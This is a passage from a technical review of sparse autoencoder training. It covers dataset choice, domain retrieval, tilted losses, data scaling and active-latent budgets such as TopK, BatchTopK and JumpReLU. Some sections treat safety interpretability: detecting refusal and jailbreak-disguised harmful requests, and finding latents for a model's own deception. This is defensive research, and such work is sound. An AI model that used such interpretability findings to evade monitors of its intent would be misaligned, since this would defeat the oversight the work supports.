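In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. One used 400 million tokens from The Pile and the other used 400 million from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers put both datasets into Qwen's chat format, so the Pile SAE's training data also included the special tokens that mark conversation turns.

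They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a few latents of each SAE. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. That chat latent fires on the special tokens after a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction often fires on words like "bomb" and "terrorists". Web text has plenty of writing about harm but few harmful instructions, which probably explains the difference.

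The choice of data mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on The Pile. (The base model is the version before chat training.) These results come from one small model and a single SAE per condition, so some of the difference could be chance.

The problem is hard to see in the usual measures. On chat text, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE explained 81%, which a reader could easily mistake for a slight, uniform loss of quality.

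Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a similar gap in a much larger dictionary, the 34-million-latent one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mixture, the most useful latent for recognising harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens. Anthropic presents this result as preliminary and doesn't give the proportion of synthetic text or say what happened to the rest of the dictionary.

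Training on more relevant data doesn't always solve the problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks held out of the training examples. A linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled activations, was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used a few latents from the existing Gemma Scope SAEs were clearly worse. Training SAEs on chat data, from scratch or by fine-tuning, closed only about half the gap.

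Smith and colleagues also added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's fine-tuning data, but it made no significant difference, so rarity in the training data can't be the whole explanation. The model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many features. A probe can combine those features, but no single latent should be expected to match the probe.

### Retrieving text for a domain

Someone interested in a topic often has only a few examples of it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use such a seed set to find more text, then train what they call a Specialized SAE on that text.

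In their physics experiment, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as the seed to search OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and kept 13.9 million tokens of related passages. They then took an SAE with 16,384 latents, already trained on OpenWebText in general, and fine-tuned it on those passages with the ordinary loss.

They compared several search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the seed, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns each passage into a vector with a separate language model and picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the seed's. A further step, TracIn, re-ranks the candidates by

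$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z'),$$

where $L$ is the SAE's loss, $z$ is a candidate and $z'$ is the seed. A large positive value means that a training step on the candidate would also lower the loss on the seed.

Dense retrieval beat BM25, especially on physics questions written in a different style from the seed, and TracIn improved results a little more. Every version beat further training on all of OpenWebText. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the differently styled questions, so the retrieved text was useful for its variety as well as its quantity.

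To measure coverage of rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most. They counted how many of the tokens in the physics papers appeared on at least one list. The Specialized SAE covered a larger share of the rare tokens than the SAE fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText did, and many of those it covered were physics terms. This is only indirect evidence of new latents, because a decoder direction can shift towards a physics term without the latent firing on different text.

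Their classification experiment is a more practical test. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier can do well on these biographies by learning gender instead of profession. On a balanced set, their classifier was 24.4% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. The remedy is to find the latents through which gender affects the classifier and delete them.

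Deleting latents with general SAEs raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. With Specialized SAEs, fine-tuned on 8 million tokens that the researchers retrieved using only five biographies, accuracy reached 88.5%. But the advantage nearly disappeared when they retrained the classifier after the deletion, with scores of 89.0% and 89.5%. The researchers also chose which latents to delete using labels from balanced data, which someone facing this problem might not have.

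In a second version of the experiment, which is more informative about capacity, the researchers kept only 4,096 of the 32,768 latents, so that the general SAE would lack many relevant ones. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6% with the general SAE and 78.8% after fine-tuning on the retrieved text. After retraining the classifier, the scores were 57.1% and 88.5%. In this task, fine-tuning on the retrieved text made up for most of the accuracy lost by cutting the width eightfold.

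### Tilting the loss towards the worst reconstructions

Even within the retrieved text, common physics concepts outnumber rare ones, and the average loss still favours them. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average over a batch of $N$ activations with

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

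where $L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on activation $i$ and $t$ is the tilt parameter. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient, which is a weighted average of the individual gradients:

$$\nabla \tilde{L}(t) = \sum_i q_i \nabla L_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\,tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,tL_j}}.$$

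For example, if three activations in a batch of four have a loss of 1 and the fourth has a loss of 5, ordinary training gives each a weight of 25%. With $t = 1$, the badly reconstructed activation gets 95% of the weight, and the tilted loss is 3.67, compared with an average loss of 2.

In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues set $t$ to a billion, so each step trained almost entirely on the worst-reconstructed activation in a batch of 64. They used SAEs with 64 latents on a tiny model trained on children's stories. The tilted SAE had a slightly higher average error than the ordinary SAE but a lower maximum error, and it reconstructed rare tokens better. Its decoder directions were also more spread out. It took 40 principal components to explain their variance, compared with 21 for the ordinary SAE.

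When Muhamed and colleagues added the tilt to the physics fine-tuning, the SAE covered a larger share of rare tokens, and the share grew with $t$. The latents tended to fire on more text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of them predicted their firing better. Without the tilt, the Specialized SAE's latents were no easier to explain than the baseline's. The researchers describe a trade-off in which tilting detects more concepts but gives less precise control over each one. Tilting also takes more compute and can make training unstable.

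The tilt gives more weight to any activation with a high loss, whether or not a missing rare feature is the cause. Engels and colleagues found that small and large SAEs reconstruct mostly the same tokens badly, so a strongly tilted loss may put much of its weight on activations that more latents would not help reconstruct.

### Fine-tuning, starting again, or training on the error

A comparison on layer 12 of Gemma 2B tested three ways to use domain text, which came from collections of school and college textbooks, each with 1 to 10 million tokens on one subject. The researchers fine-tuned a general SAE on the textbooks, trained a small SAE on them from scratch, and trained another small SAE on the general SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$. They added the last SAE's output to the general SAE's reconstruction, so the small SAE's latents only had to represent what the general SAE had missed.

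Fine-tuning and training from scratch were slightly better at restoring the model's predictions on textbook text. But fine-tuning hardly changed the encoder. The fine-tuned latents fired on web text almost exactly as often as before, and most strongly on the same texts, so people would interpret them the same way. Fine-tuning lowered the loss through small adjustments across the whole dictionary and produced hardly any new latents.

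The error-trained SAE found new features. Compared with latents from the other two methods, its typical latent was rarer on web text and less similar to any latent in the general dictionary. Two people rated how specific 100 latents from each small SAE were to mathematics, without knowing which SAE each latent came from, and gave the error-trained latents higher scores on average. The results for biology were similar. All of these results come from a single model, and the researchers describe their conclusions as tentative.

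This complicates the case for Specialized SAEs, which also come from fine-tuning. Their coverage test measured only decoder directions, which can change while the encoder stays nearly the same. However, the Specialized SAEs in the biography experiment had 908 latents active above a small threshold, compared with 602 in the general SAEs, so some latents did fire differently. The amount of text and the training settings also differed, and either could explain the disagreement.

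Fine-tuning is attractive because it needs little data. According to *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, an SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B needed only 5 million chat activations to become competitive with a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. That comparison was based on sparsity and reconstruction, though, and an SAE can improve on both without gaining any new latents. Smith and colleagues also tried randomly resetting some latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones had become hard to change, but found no clear benefit for detecting harmful requests.

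Training an SAE from scratch on text from one domain devotes all its latents to that domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this with layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance on this text than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width, at every sparsity level they compared. Less of the remaining error was linearly predictable, as one would expect if latents otherwise used for other topics had gone to medical features. The SAEs had latents for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, for example.

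Some of the gain may come from the examples' format rather than their medical content. O'Neill and colleagues gave all their examples a uniform structure so that the SAE wouldn't need many latents for it, and about 94% of the examples came from a single set of entrance-exam questions. An SAE can reconstruct such repetitive text well without learning much that applies to doctors' notes or medical papers. The domain can also be too narrow. Once its main features have latents, training can still lower the loss by using the remaining latents to split those features into ever finer combinations.

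### Fresh activations and repeated ones

A domain may not have 500 million tokens of text, so it matters whether repeating a smaller set works as well. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) distinguishes the number of unique activations, $U$, from the total number processed during training, $N_{\text{total}}$, which counts repeats. If $N_{\text{total}}$ is 640 million and $U$ is 40 million, the SAE trains on each activation 16 times.

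They trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with an average of 32 active latents, varying $U$ while holding $N_{\text{total}}$ fixed. Explained variance rose quickly with $U$ and then levelled off. The table gives the smallest tested value of $U$ that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance, followed by the next value tested.

| Latents | 128M total | 640M total | 1.28B total |
|---|---|---|---|
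| 16k | 8M–16M | 20M–40M | 20M–40M |
| 32k | 16M–32M | 40M–80M | 40M–80M |
| 64k | 16M–32M | 80M–160M | 80M–160M |
| 128k | 16M–32M | 80M–160M | 160M–320M |

With the largest budget, doubling the dictionary's width doubles the number of unique activations it needs. The widest dictionary needs 160 million, an eighth of the total. The number also depends on the text. With 32,000 latents and 640 million total activations, an SAE needed 80 million unique activations for mathematical text but 40 million for Python code.

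To describe how repetition loses its value, Koriagin and colleagues convert $U$ into an effective number of activations,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{U} - 1.$$

Here $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how many repeats are useful. In the simpler version of their fit, $R^*$ is 13.7 for every width. Forty million activations seen 16 times are then equivalent to about 405 million fresh ones, and further repetition could not raise that above 588 million. In a better-fitting version, $R^*$ shrinks by about 30% with each doubling of width, so wider dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

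These savings apply to average reconstruction and may not hold for rare features. If a feature appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that it is absent from $U$ unique activations is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens and a set of 40 million, that is 67%. The real chance is higher, because occurrences tend to cluster in the same documents. Training on the same set repeatedly doesn't change this chance. Explained variance would not reveal the absence, since Koriagin and colleagues measured it on one million held-out tokens, which would probably not contain the feature. Someone who wants latents for rare features should therefore collect many more unique activations than the table suggests, or choose text where those features are common.

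Individual latents also keep changing after reconstruction has levelled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. It pairs each latent with one in the reference and counts it as shared if the cosine similarity between their encoder directions and that between their decoder directions are both above 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared latents was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already very close to the reference by 25 million. Lack of data doesn't account for all the mismatch, since SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also learn substantially different latents.

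Ghosh and colleagues also tested farthest-point sampling, which doesn't require naming a domain. It repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, which gives unusual activations a larger share of the training set. The resulting latents were easier to explain than those from random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The method also favours long vectors. With 5 million Gemma activations, the average length was 29% above normal. Whatever makes activations long may have little to do with the features one wants to find.

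### A safety mixture and what it costs

SKwra's *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, a set of SAEs for three recent open models, is a current example of choosing training activations for safety work. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 500 million tokens. Half the tokens come from SlimPajama, a general text collection, and half from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts for safety research, with responses written by the target model. Half the activations come from the model's base version and half from its chat version, so one dictionary covers both.

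*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses a more cautious blend, also with 500 million tokens, of 64% from The Pile, 35% from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1% from a dataset used to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more widely. Suppose a feature appears on one in 10,000 tokens of the specialised data and nowhere else. The feature would occur 25,000 times in training at a 50% share, well above the threshold of about 7,000 from the start of this section, but only 500 times at a 1% share.

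The larger share leaves less for everything else. Replacing half the general text halves the frequency of every feature that appears only there. A feature that occurred once in 50,000 tokens now occurs once in 100,000, so in a dictionary of 65,536 latents it goes from probably having a latent to probably not having one. Kissane and colleagues measured the effect in the extreme case, training on chat data alone. Compared with the Pile SAE, the chat SAE reduced the loss added on chat text from 0.50 to 0.39 but increased it on The Pile from 0.28 to 0.62.

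Choosing the data also requires suspecting in advance which domain matters. Retrieval needs only a handful of examples, but someone still has to supply them, and low-quality or unrepresentative examples will retrieve the wrong text. Using the model's gradients to steer training doesn't remove the need to pick a domain, because gradients on text where a feature never acts contain no information about that feature.

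It is also not enough for the text to be about the right subject. The Pile contains a lot of writing about harm, and the SAE trained on it learned a latent for mentions of harm instead of one for refusing. Similarly, someone who wants a latent for a model's own deception may need transcripts in which the model deceives people, since articles and stories about deception could produce a latent for the topic instead.

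## Setting the number of active latents and sharing them among tokens

The training text determines how often each feature appears, and the active budget $k$ determines how many latents can fire on each token. A larger $k$ lowers the reconstruction error but gives a person more latents to read per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a wrong $k$ also changes which directions the latents learn. They therefore consider it a mistake to plot reconstruction error against $k$ and treat any reasonably small $k$ as acceptable, as papers usually do.

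### How a wrong budget mixes features

They began with artificial activations built from five orthogonal features. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average, and the first was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started a second SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, these latents picked up some of the opposite direction.

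A small calculation shows why. Suppose feature $a$ is present on 60% of the tokens that contain feature $b$ and on 30% of the tokens that don't, both have strength 1 when present, and $a$ never gets a slot. The decoder's bias can add $0.3a$ to every reconstruction, but reconstructions of tokens with $b$ still lack another $0.3a$ on average. A latent with decoder direction $b + 0.3a$ adds the missing part, so it gives a lower squared error than one with direction $b$. If we swap the two percentages, the best direction becomes $b - 0.3a$. If $a$ is equally common with and without $b$, the best direction is $b$.

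Negative correlations are very common in language because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

A larger experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for frequent features were especially bad.

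At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had bad latents but a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 (4.88). More training would not fix this, and on a plot of error against sparsity, the correct dictionary would look worse than the incorrect one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also reports that, on artificial data, the type of SAE with the best reconstruction did not have the best feature quality.

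These artificial dictionaries had one latent for every feature. A language model probably has many features with no latent, and the calculation above applies to them too, since it only requires that $a$ never gets a slot. The right $k$ for a narrow dictionary may therefore differ from the number of features present on a token, and there may be no $k$ that removes the mixing completely.

A low $k$ also makes dead latents harder to recover. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that in SAEs trained on a weather-forecasting model, these latents took much longer to start firing again when $k$ was low, especially in wide dictionaries.

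### Finding a suitable budget

Nobody knows how many features a real activation contains, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to detect mixing without that number. If each latent's decoder direction matches a single feature, most latents should have almost no overlap with a typical activation, because their features are absent from it. If the directions mix several features, many latents will overlap with the activation.

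To measure this, they take a batch of $B$ activations, subtract the decoder's bias, and project each activation onto all $N$ decoder directions. They sort the resulting $BN$ numbers from largest to smallest and take the one at position $nB$, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0. A smaller value suggests less mixing. On the artificial data with 50 features, both this value and the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions were lowest at the true L0 of 11.

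They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values, and set $n$ to 16,000. The measure rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near this point also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept using only a few latents. The suggested L0 range for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was 200 to 250. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the *SAEBench* configuration for the same layer, whose target is 80.

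The measure is better at detecting a budget that is too low than one that is too high. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it stayed nearly flat above the bend and reached its minimum in the flat part, so researchers have to pick the bend by eye. Using the measure also requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They tested only a few layers, and sparse probing is indirect evidence that the latents match the model's features.

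If the right L0 is uncertain, starting too high seems safer than starting too low. On the artificial data, an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and decreased to 11 learned the correct features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and increased to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

There may also be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, most projections were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group had much larger values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

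### Latents that disappear under paraphrase

These results suggest raising $k$ in most public SAEs, but *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a drawback. The paper measured a latent's sensitivity, the probability that a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. If a latent fires on ten texts with three paraphrases each, and on 18 of the 30 paraphrases, its sensitivity is 0.6. Someone using a latent to detect a topic would want high sensitivity.

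Larger dictionaries usually come with a larger $k$, so Huang and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 and $k$ values of 32, 64 and 128. They trained each of the nine combinations three times, on 10 million tokens each time. They used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases and checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The table shows averages over the three widths.

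| | $k=32$ | $k=64$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of rare latents | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Texts with a nearly tied cutoff | 10% | 27% | 54% |

Sensitivity barely changed with width when averaged over $k$ instead, at 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 for the three widths. Reconstruction moved in the opposite direction from sensitivity. At the largest width, the mean squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128.

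However, Huang and colleagues' numbers are hard to reconcile. Their main experiment gives a sensitivity of 0.585 for a width of 12,288 with $k = 128$. If that value also held in the nine-way comparison, the other two settings of $k$ would have to average about 0.56 at this width, and sensitivity would not fall as $k$ increases. An appendix table gives 0.454 for what appears to be the same setting, which would fit the reported decline much better.

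Huang and colleagues call a latent "rare" if it fires on 0.5% to 5% of activations. With a width of 12,288 and $k = 128$, filling every slot would make the average latent fire on about 1% of activations, so firing rates in this range are quite ordinary. Of the 11,892 live latents in that configuration, 2,599 counted as rare, and about 8,760 fired too seldom to be included. The study therefore provides little evidence about features that occur once in a million tokens. Since a larger $k$ makes latents fire more often, the rare group probably contains different latents at different values of $k$.

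### The margin at the cutoff

Under TopK, a latent can stop firing because other latents' scores have risen above its own, even if its score hasn't changed. If four latents have scores of 3.1, 2.2, 0.9 and 0.4, then with $k = 2$ the second has a margin of $2.2 - 0.9 = 1.3$, the amount its score can drop before the third replaces it. With $k = 3$, the third latent also fires, with a margin of $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$. Raising $k$ moves the cutoff down the ranking, where many latents tend to have similar weak scores.

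A latent with a negative score doesn't fire even if it is among the top $k$. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, includes this in the definition. Write $a_i$ for latent $i$'s score and $a_{(k+1)}$ for the largest score that doesn't get a slot. The margin of a latent that fires is then

$$\mu_i = a_i - \max\big(a_{(k+1)},\,0\big).$$

Huang and colleagues sorted the active latents into eight equal groups by their distance from the cutoff. In the closest group, 94% dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. In pairs of one latent that dropped out and one that stayed, the one that dropped out was closer to the cutoff about 73% of the time at layer 8, and 75% to 85% of the time at six other layers.

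Some of these dropouts may be correct, not errors of the selection rule. A latent can have a small margin because its feature is only weakly present, and a paraphrase may remove that feature. For example, a latent for a particular word should stop firing when the word is gone.

Li found the same fragility in public SAEs for three Pythia models. These SAEs have only 16 or 32 active latents per token, so a small $k$ evidently doesn't prevent the problem. Setting a single latent to zero at one layer changed which latents fired at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and the latents that started or stopped firing accounted for most of the change at that next layer.

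### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues tried the obvious fix of training the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff. This roughly halved the share of texts with a nearly tied cutoff, but the mean squared error quadrupled, the proportion of live latents fell from 97% to 73%, and sensitivity got worse.

A more targeted penalty worked better. For a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$, let $S(x)$ be the latents that fire on $x$, and let $B(x')$ be a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff on $x'$. The penalty is

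$$\lambda \;\underset{i \in S(x)}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \max\big(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big),$$

with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.004$. If a latent that fired on the original text scores 0.50 on the paraphrase and $B(x')$ is 0.55, the latent contributes 0.06 to the average. A score of 0.56 or more would contribute nothing. The penalty asks only that the latent stay ahead of its closest competitors.

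On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the settings, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points. Reconstruction and the number of live latents barely changed. On the 148 pairs used to choose the settings, the gain was 12.3 points.

Part of the gain seems to come from latents firing more widely. In a separate check, the penalty raised the share of rare latents that fired again on a paraphrase of the same text from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share that fired on a paraphrase of an unrelated text by nearly as much, from 45.2% to 50.7%.

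Most of the evidence comes from one layer of GPT-2 small, and the penalty had much less effect elsewhere. It raised sensitivity by 1.7 points on a Qwen model, where the baseline was already 0.929, and lowered it by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma is also a small exception to the finding about width, because widening its dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents at a fixed $k$ of 64 lowered sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647. The paraphrase tests average each text's activations over its tokens before passing them to the SAE, though the SAE learns to reconstruct single tokens. An average over many tokens probably contains more weak features than one token does, which would put more latents near the cutoff.

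These findings don't directly contradict the case for an L0 of around 200, because the two studies used different models and widths and measured different things. A latent could have a clean direction but an unstable place in the ranking, so someone choosing $k$ would do best to measure both.

### Sharing slots across a batch

Plain TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, though some tokens need far fewer than others. The beginning-of-text token is an extreme case, because the model's activation on it is always the same and one latent can reconstruct it. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the $n \times k$ largest latent activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so each token can use more or fewer than $k$ latents while the average stays at $k$.

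Ayonrinde (2024) independently proposed nearly the same rule, under the name Mutual Choice, in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. The paper also introduces Feature Choice, in which each latent has a quota of tokens and fires on those where it scores highest.

The table shows how these rules share eight slots among four tokens and six latents, A to F. TopK uses $k = 2$. Under Feature Choice, A has a quota of three tokens and every other latent has a quota of one.

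| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | TopK | BatchTopK | Feature Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | A, E | A | A |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A, B | A | A, F |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A, B | A, B, C, D | B, C, D |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | A, C | A, C | A, E |

Token 1 needs only latent A, but TopK also fires E, which scores 0.4. On token 3, TopK leaves out C and D, although both score much higher than 0.4. BatchTopK moves one slot each from tokens 1 and 2 to token 3. Feature Choice fires every latent, but it gives A's three places to tokens 1, 2 and 4, where A scores higher than on token 3. A therefore doesn't fire on token 3, even though it has the highest score there.

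Suppose the decoder directions are orthogonal with length one, and each score equals the activation's strength in that direction. Firing a latent with score $s$ then lowers the squared error by $s^2$. The total squared error before any latent fires is 63.6, of which TopK removes 50.5, BatchTopK 57.3 and Feature Choice 48.7. Under these assumptions, BatchTopK always removes at least as much error as the other two, because it keeps the eight largest scores, which also have the largest squares.

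In real dictionaries, directions overlap. If two latents point in nearly the same direction, both can score highly on a token even though the second adds almost nothing to the first. The assumption that latents with higher scores matter more, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic, doesn't account for this overlap. It also doesn't account for how much each latent affects the model's output, which some later methods estimate from gradients.

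*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of a sparsity penalty. TopK is equivalent to setting a separate penalty for each token so that exactly $k$ latents fire, while BatchTopK is equivalent to using the same penalty for every token in the batch.

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, training each SAE on a billion tokens. With the same average number of active latents, BatchTopK generally had lower reconstruction error and degraded the model's predictions less. One BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, and the tokens with very few active latents were mostly beginning-of-sequence tokens.

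During training, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. In the table, B scores 1.5 on token 4 but doesn't fire because token 3 has so many high scores. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. They take the smallest score that got a slot in each batch and average it over multiple batches. In this batch, that score is 1.7.

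Sharing active latents among tokens also changes which latents are selected. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with extreme scores take slots from latents that fire moderately but consistently. It proposes first choosing a set of candidate latents, then selecting the active ones only from that set. This suits someone who wants the moderate latents, but someone looking for rare features might prefer to select from all latents.

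### A threshold for each latent

JumpReLU keeps latent $i$'s score $a_i$ if it exceeds that latent's own threshold $\theta_i$ and sets it to zero otherwise, so a latent whose scores are usually small can fire even when other latents have larger scores. Latent E in the table could fire on token 4 with a threshold of 0.8, while latent A's threshold could be 2.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024) trains these thresholds by minimizing the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. A small change in a threshold usually doesn't change this loss, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The method instead uses an approximate gradient when a score falls within a narrow window around the threshold, so only tokens where the latent barely fires or almost fires affect its threshold.

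Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for using a slot. In the idealised case with orthogonal directions, a latent should fire when $s^2 > \lambda$, so every latent has the same threshold, $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Real thresholds presumably differ because the directions overlap, which adds more noise to some latents' scores than to others.

The drawback is that the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and then finds out what L0 it produces. To get close to 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used $\lambda$ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B. On GPT-2, BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU and did less damage to the model's predictions. On Gemma, BatchTopK reconstructed better at every setting, but JumpReLU did less damage to predictions except at the lowest L0.

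Newer training methods may make the search for $\lambda$ less of a problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's version of JumpReLU on their artificial data, L0 stayed near the correct value over a wide range of $\lambda$. On Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU also did much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high. They suspect that separate thresholds help when a single cutoff would be too strict for some latents and too loose for others. JumpReLU is still used for large dictionaries, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

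However, giving each latent its own threshold doesn't make latents stable under paraphrase. In a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, Huang and colleagues found that paraphrasing turned off 62% of the active latents closest to their thresholds, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. Their ranking penalty would have to be changed for JumpReLU, because it compares latents with one another rather than with their own thresholds.

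### Letting each latent choose its tokens

Feature Choice comes closest to setting the allocation of slots directly, because someone has to decide each latent's quota. Ayonrinde first tried giving every latent the same number of tokens. This did worse than unequal quotas by more than 10 percentage points of loss recovered. The preferred version ranks latents by how often they fire and gives the latent at rank $i$ a quota

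$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$ for GPT-2 small. The first latent then fires about 129 times as often as the thousandth.

These values come from fitting the curve to the firing frequencies of existing SAEs. The quotas therefore reproduce the unequal division that ordinary training produces, except that no latent's firing frequency can fall to zero. They determine how often a latent fires, but not which feature it represents.

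Ayonrinde trained SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small with Mutual Choice, using auxiliary losses to keep latents in use. He then fine-tuned some of them with Feature Choice and no auxiliary loss. Both kinds of SAE recovered more of the model's loss than TopK SAEs at equal sparsity. The Feature Choice SAEs had no dead latents at widths of about 6,000, 16 million, and 34 million.

The dead-latent result gives only limited support for Feature Choice. At 6,000 latents, neither Feature Choice nor ordinary TopK had any dead latents. For the larger sizes, Ayonrinde compares Feature Choice with the dead-latent rates of 7% from Gao and colleagues and 65% from Templeton and colleagues, but those SAEs were trained on much larger models. Feature Choice also gives each latent a quota that forces it to fire somewhere, so firing is weak evidence that a latent has learned a feature.

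This is a particular problem for rare features. Ayonrinde's batches contain 1,536 tokens, so a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens appears in about one batch in 6,500. If its latent must fire in every batch, nearly all of the latent's training comes from unrelated tokens, which will pull its direction away from the feature.

At very large widths, a batch has too few slots for every latent to fire. With 300 active latents per token, a batch of 1,536 tokens has 460,800 slots, enough for at most 1.4% of 34 million latents. Smaller quotas spread over many batches would ease both problems, but a latent could then go a long time without firing.

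### Estimating the budget from the input

BatchTopK gives a token more active latents when it has more high scores. Two other methods estimate the number separately. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) base it on the complexity of the text, a signal from outside the SAE. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rate passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then fitted a linear probe that predicts the combined rating $c$ from the model's activation on the passage's last token.

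The predicted rating determines the budget through

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(r - 0.5)}}, \qquad r = \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}},$$

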